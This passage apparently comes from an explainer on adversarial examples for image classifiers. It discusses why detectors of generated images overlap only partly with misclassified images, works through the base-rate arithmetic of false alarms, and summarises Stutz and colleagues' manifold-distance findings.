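Generated images and misclassified images also overlap only partly. Most generated images are harmless, and classifiers label many of them correctly. Some adversarial images are genuine photographs, such as those in ImageNet-A or a camera's picture of a specially manufactured stop sign, so even a perfect detector of generated images would let them through.

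A detector's flags are even less useful when adversarial images are rare. If 1,000 of a million images are adversarial, and a detector flags 95% of them and 1% of the rest, it raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Fewer than one in eleven flagged images is then adversarial.

Stutz and colleagues could easily separate pixel attacks from test images by their distance from the manifold, but measuring that distance required the original image, which a defender doesn't have. When their generators were accurate, the distance barely separated latent attacks from ordinary test images. A detector could instead look for traces that a particular generator leaves in its images, but an attacker could switch generators or add the detector's gradient to the guidance.
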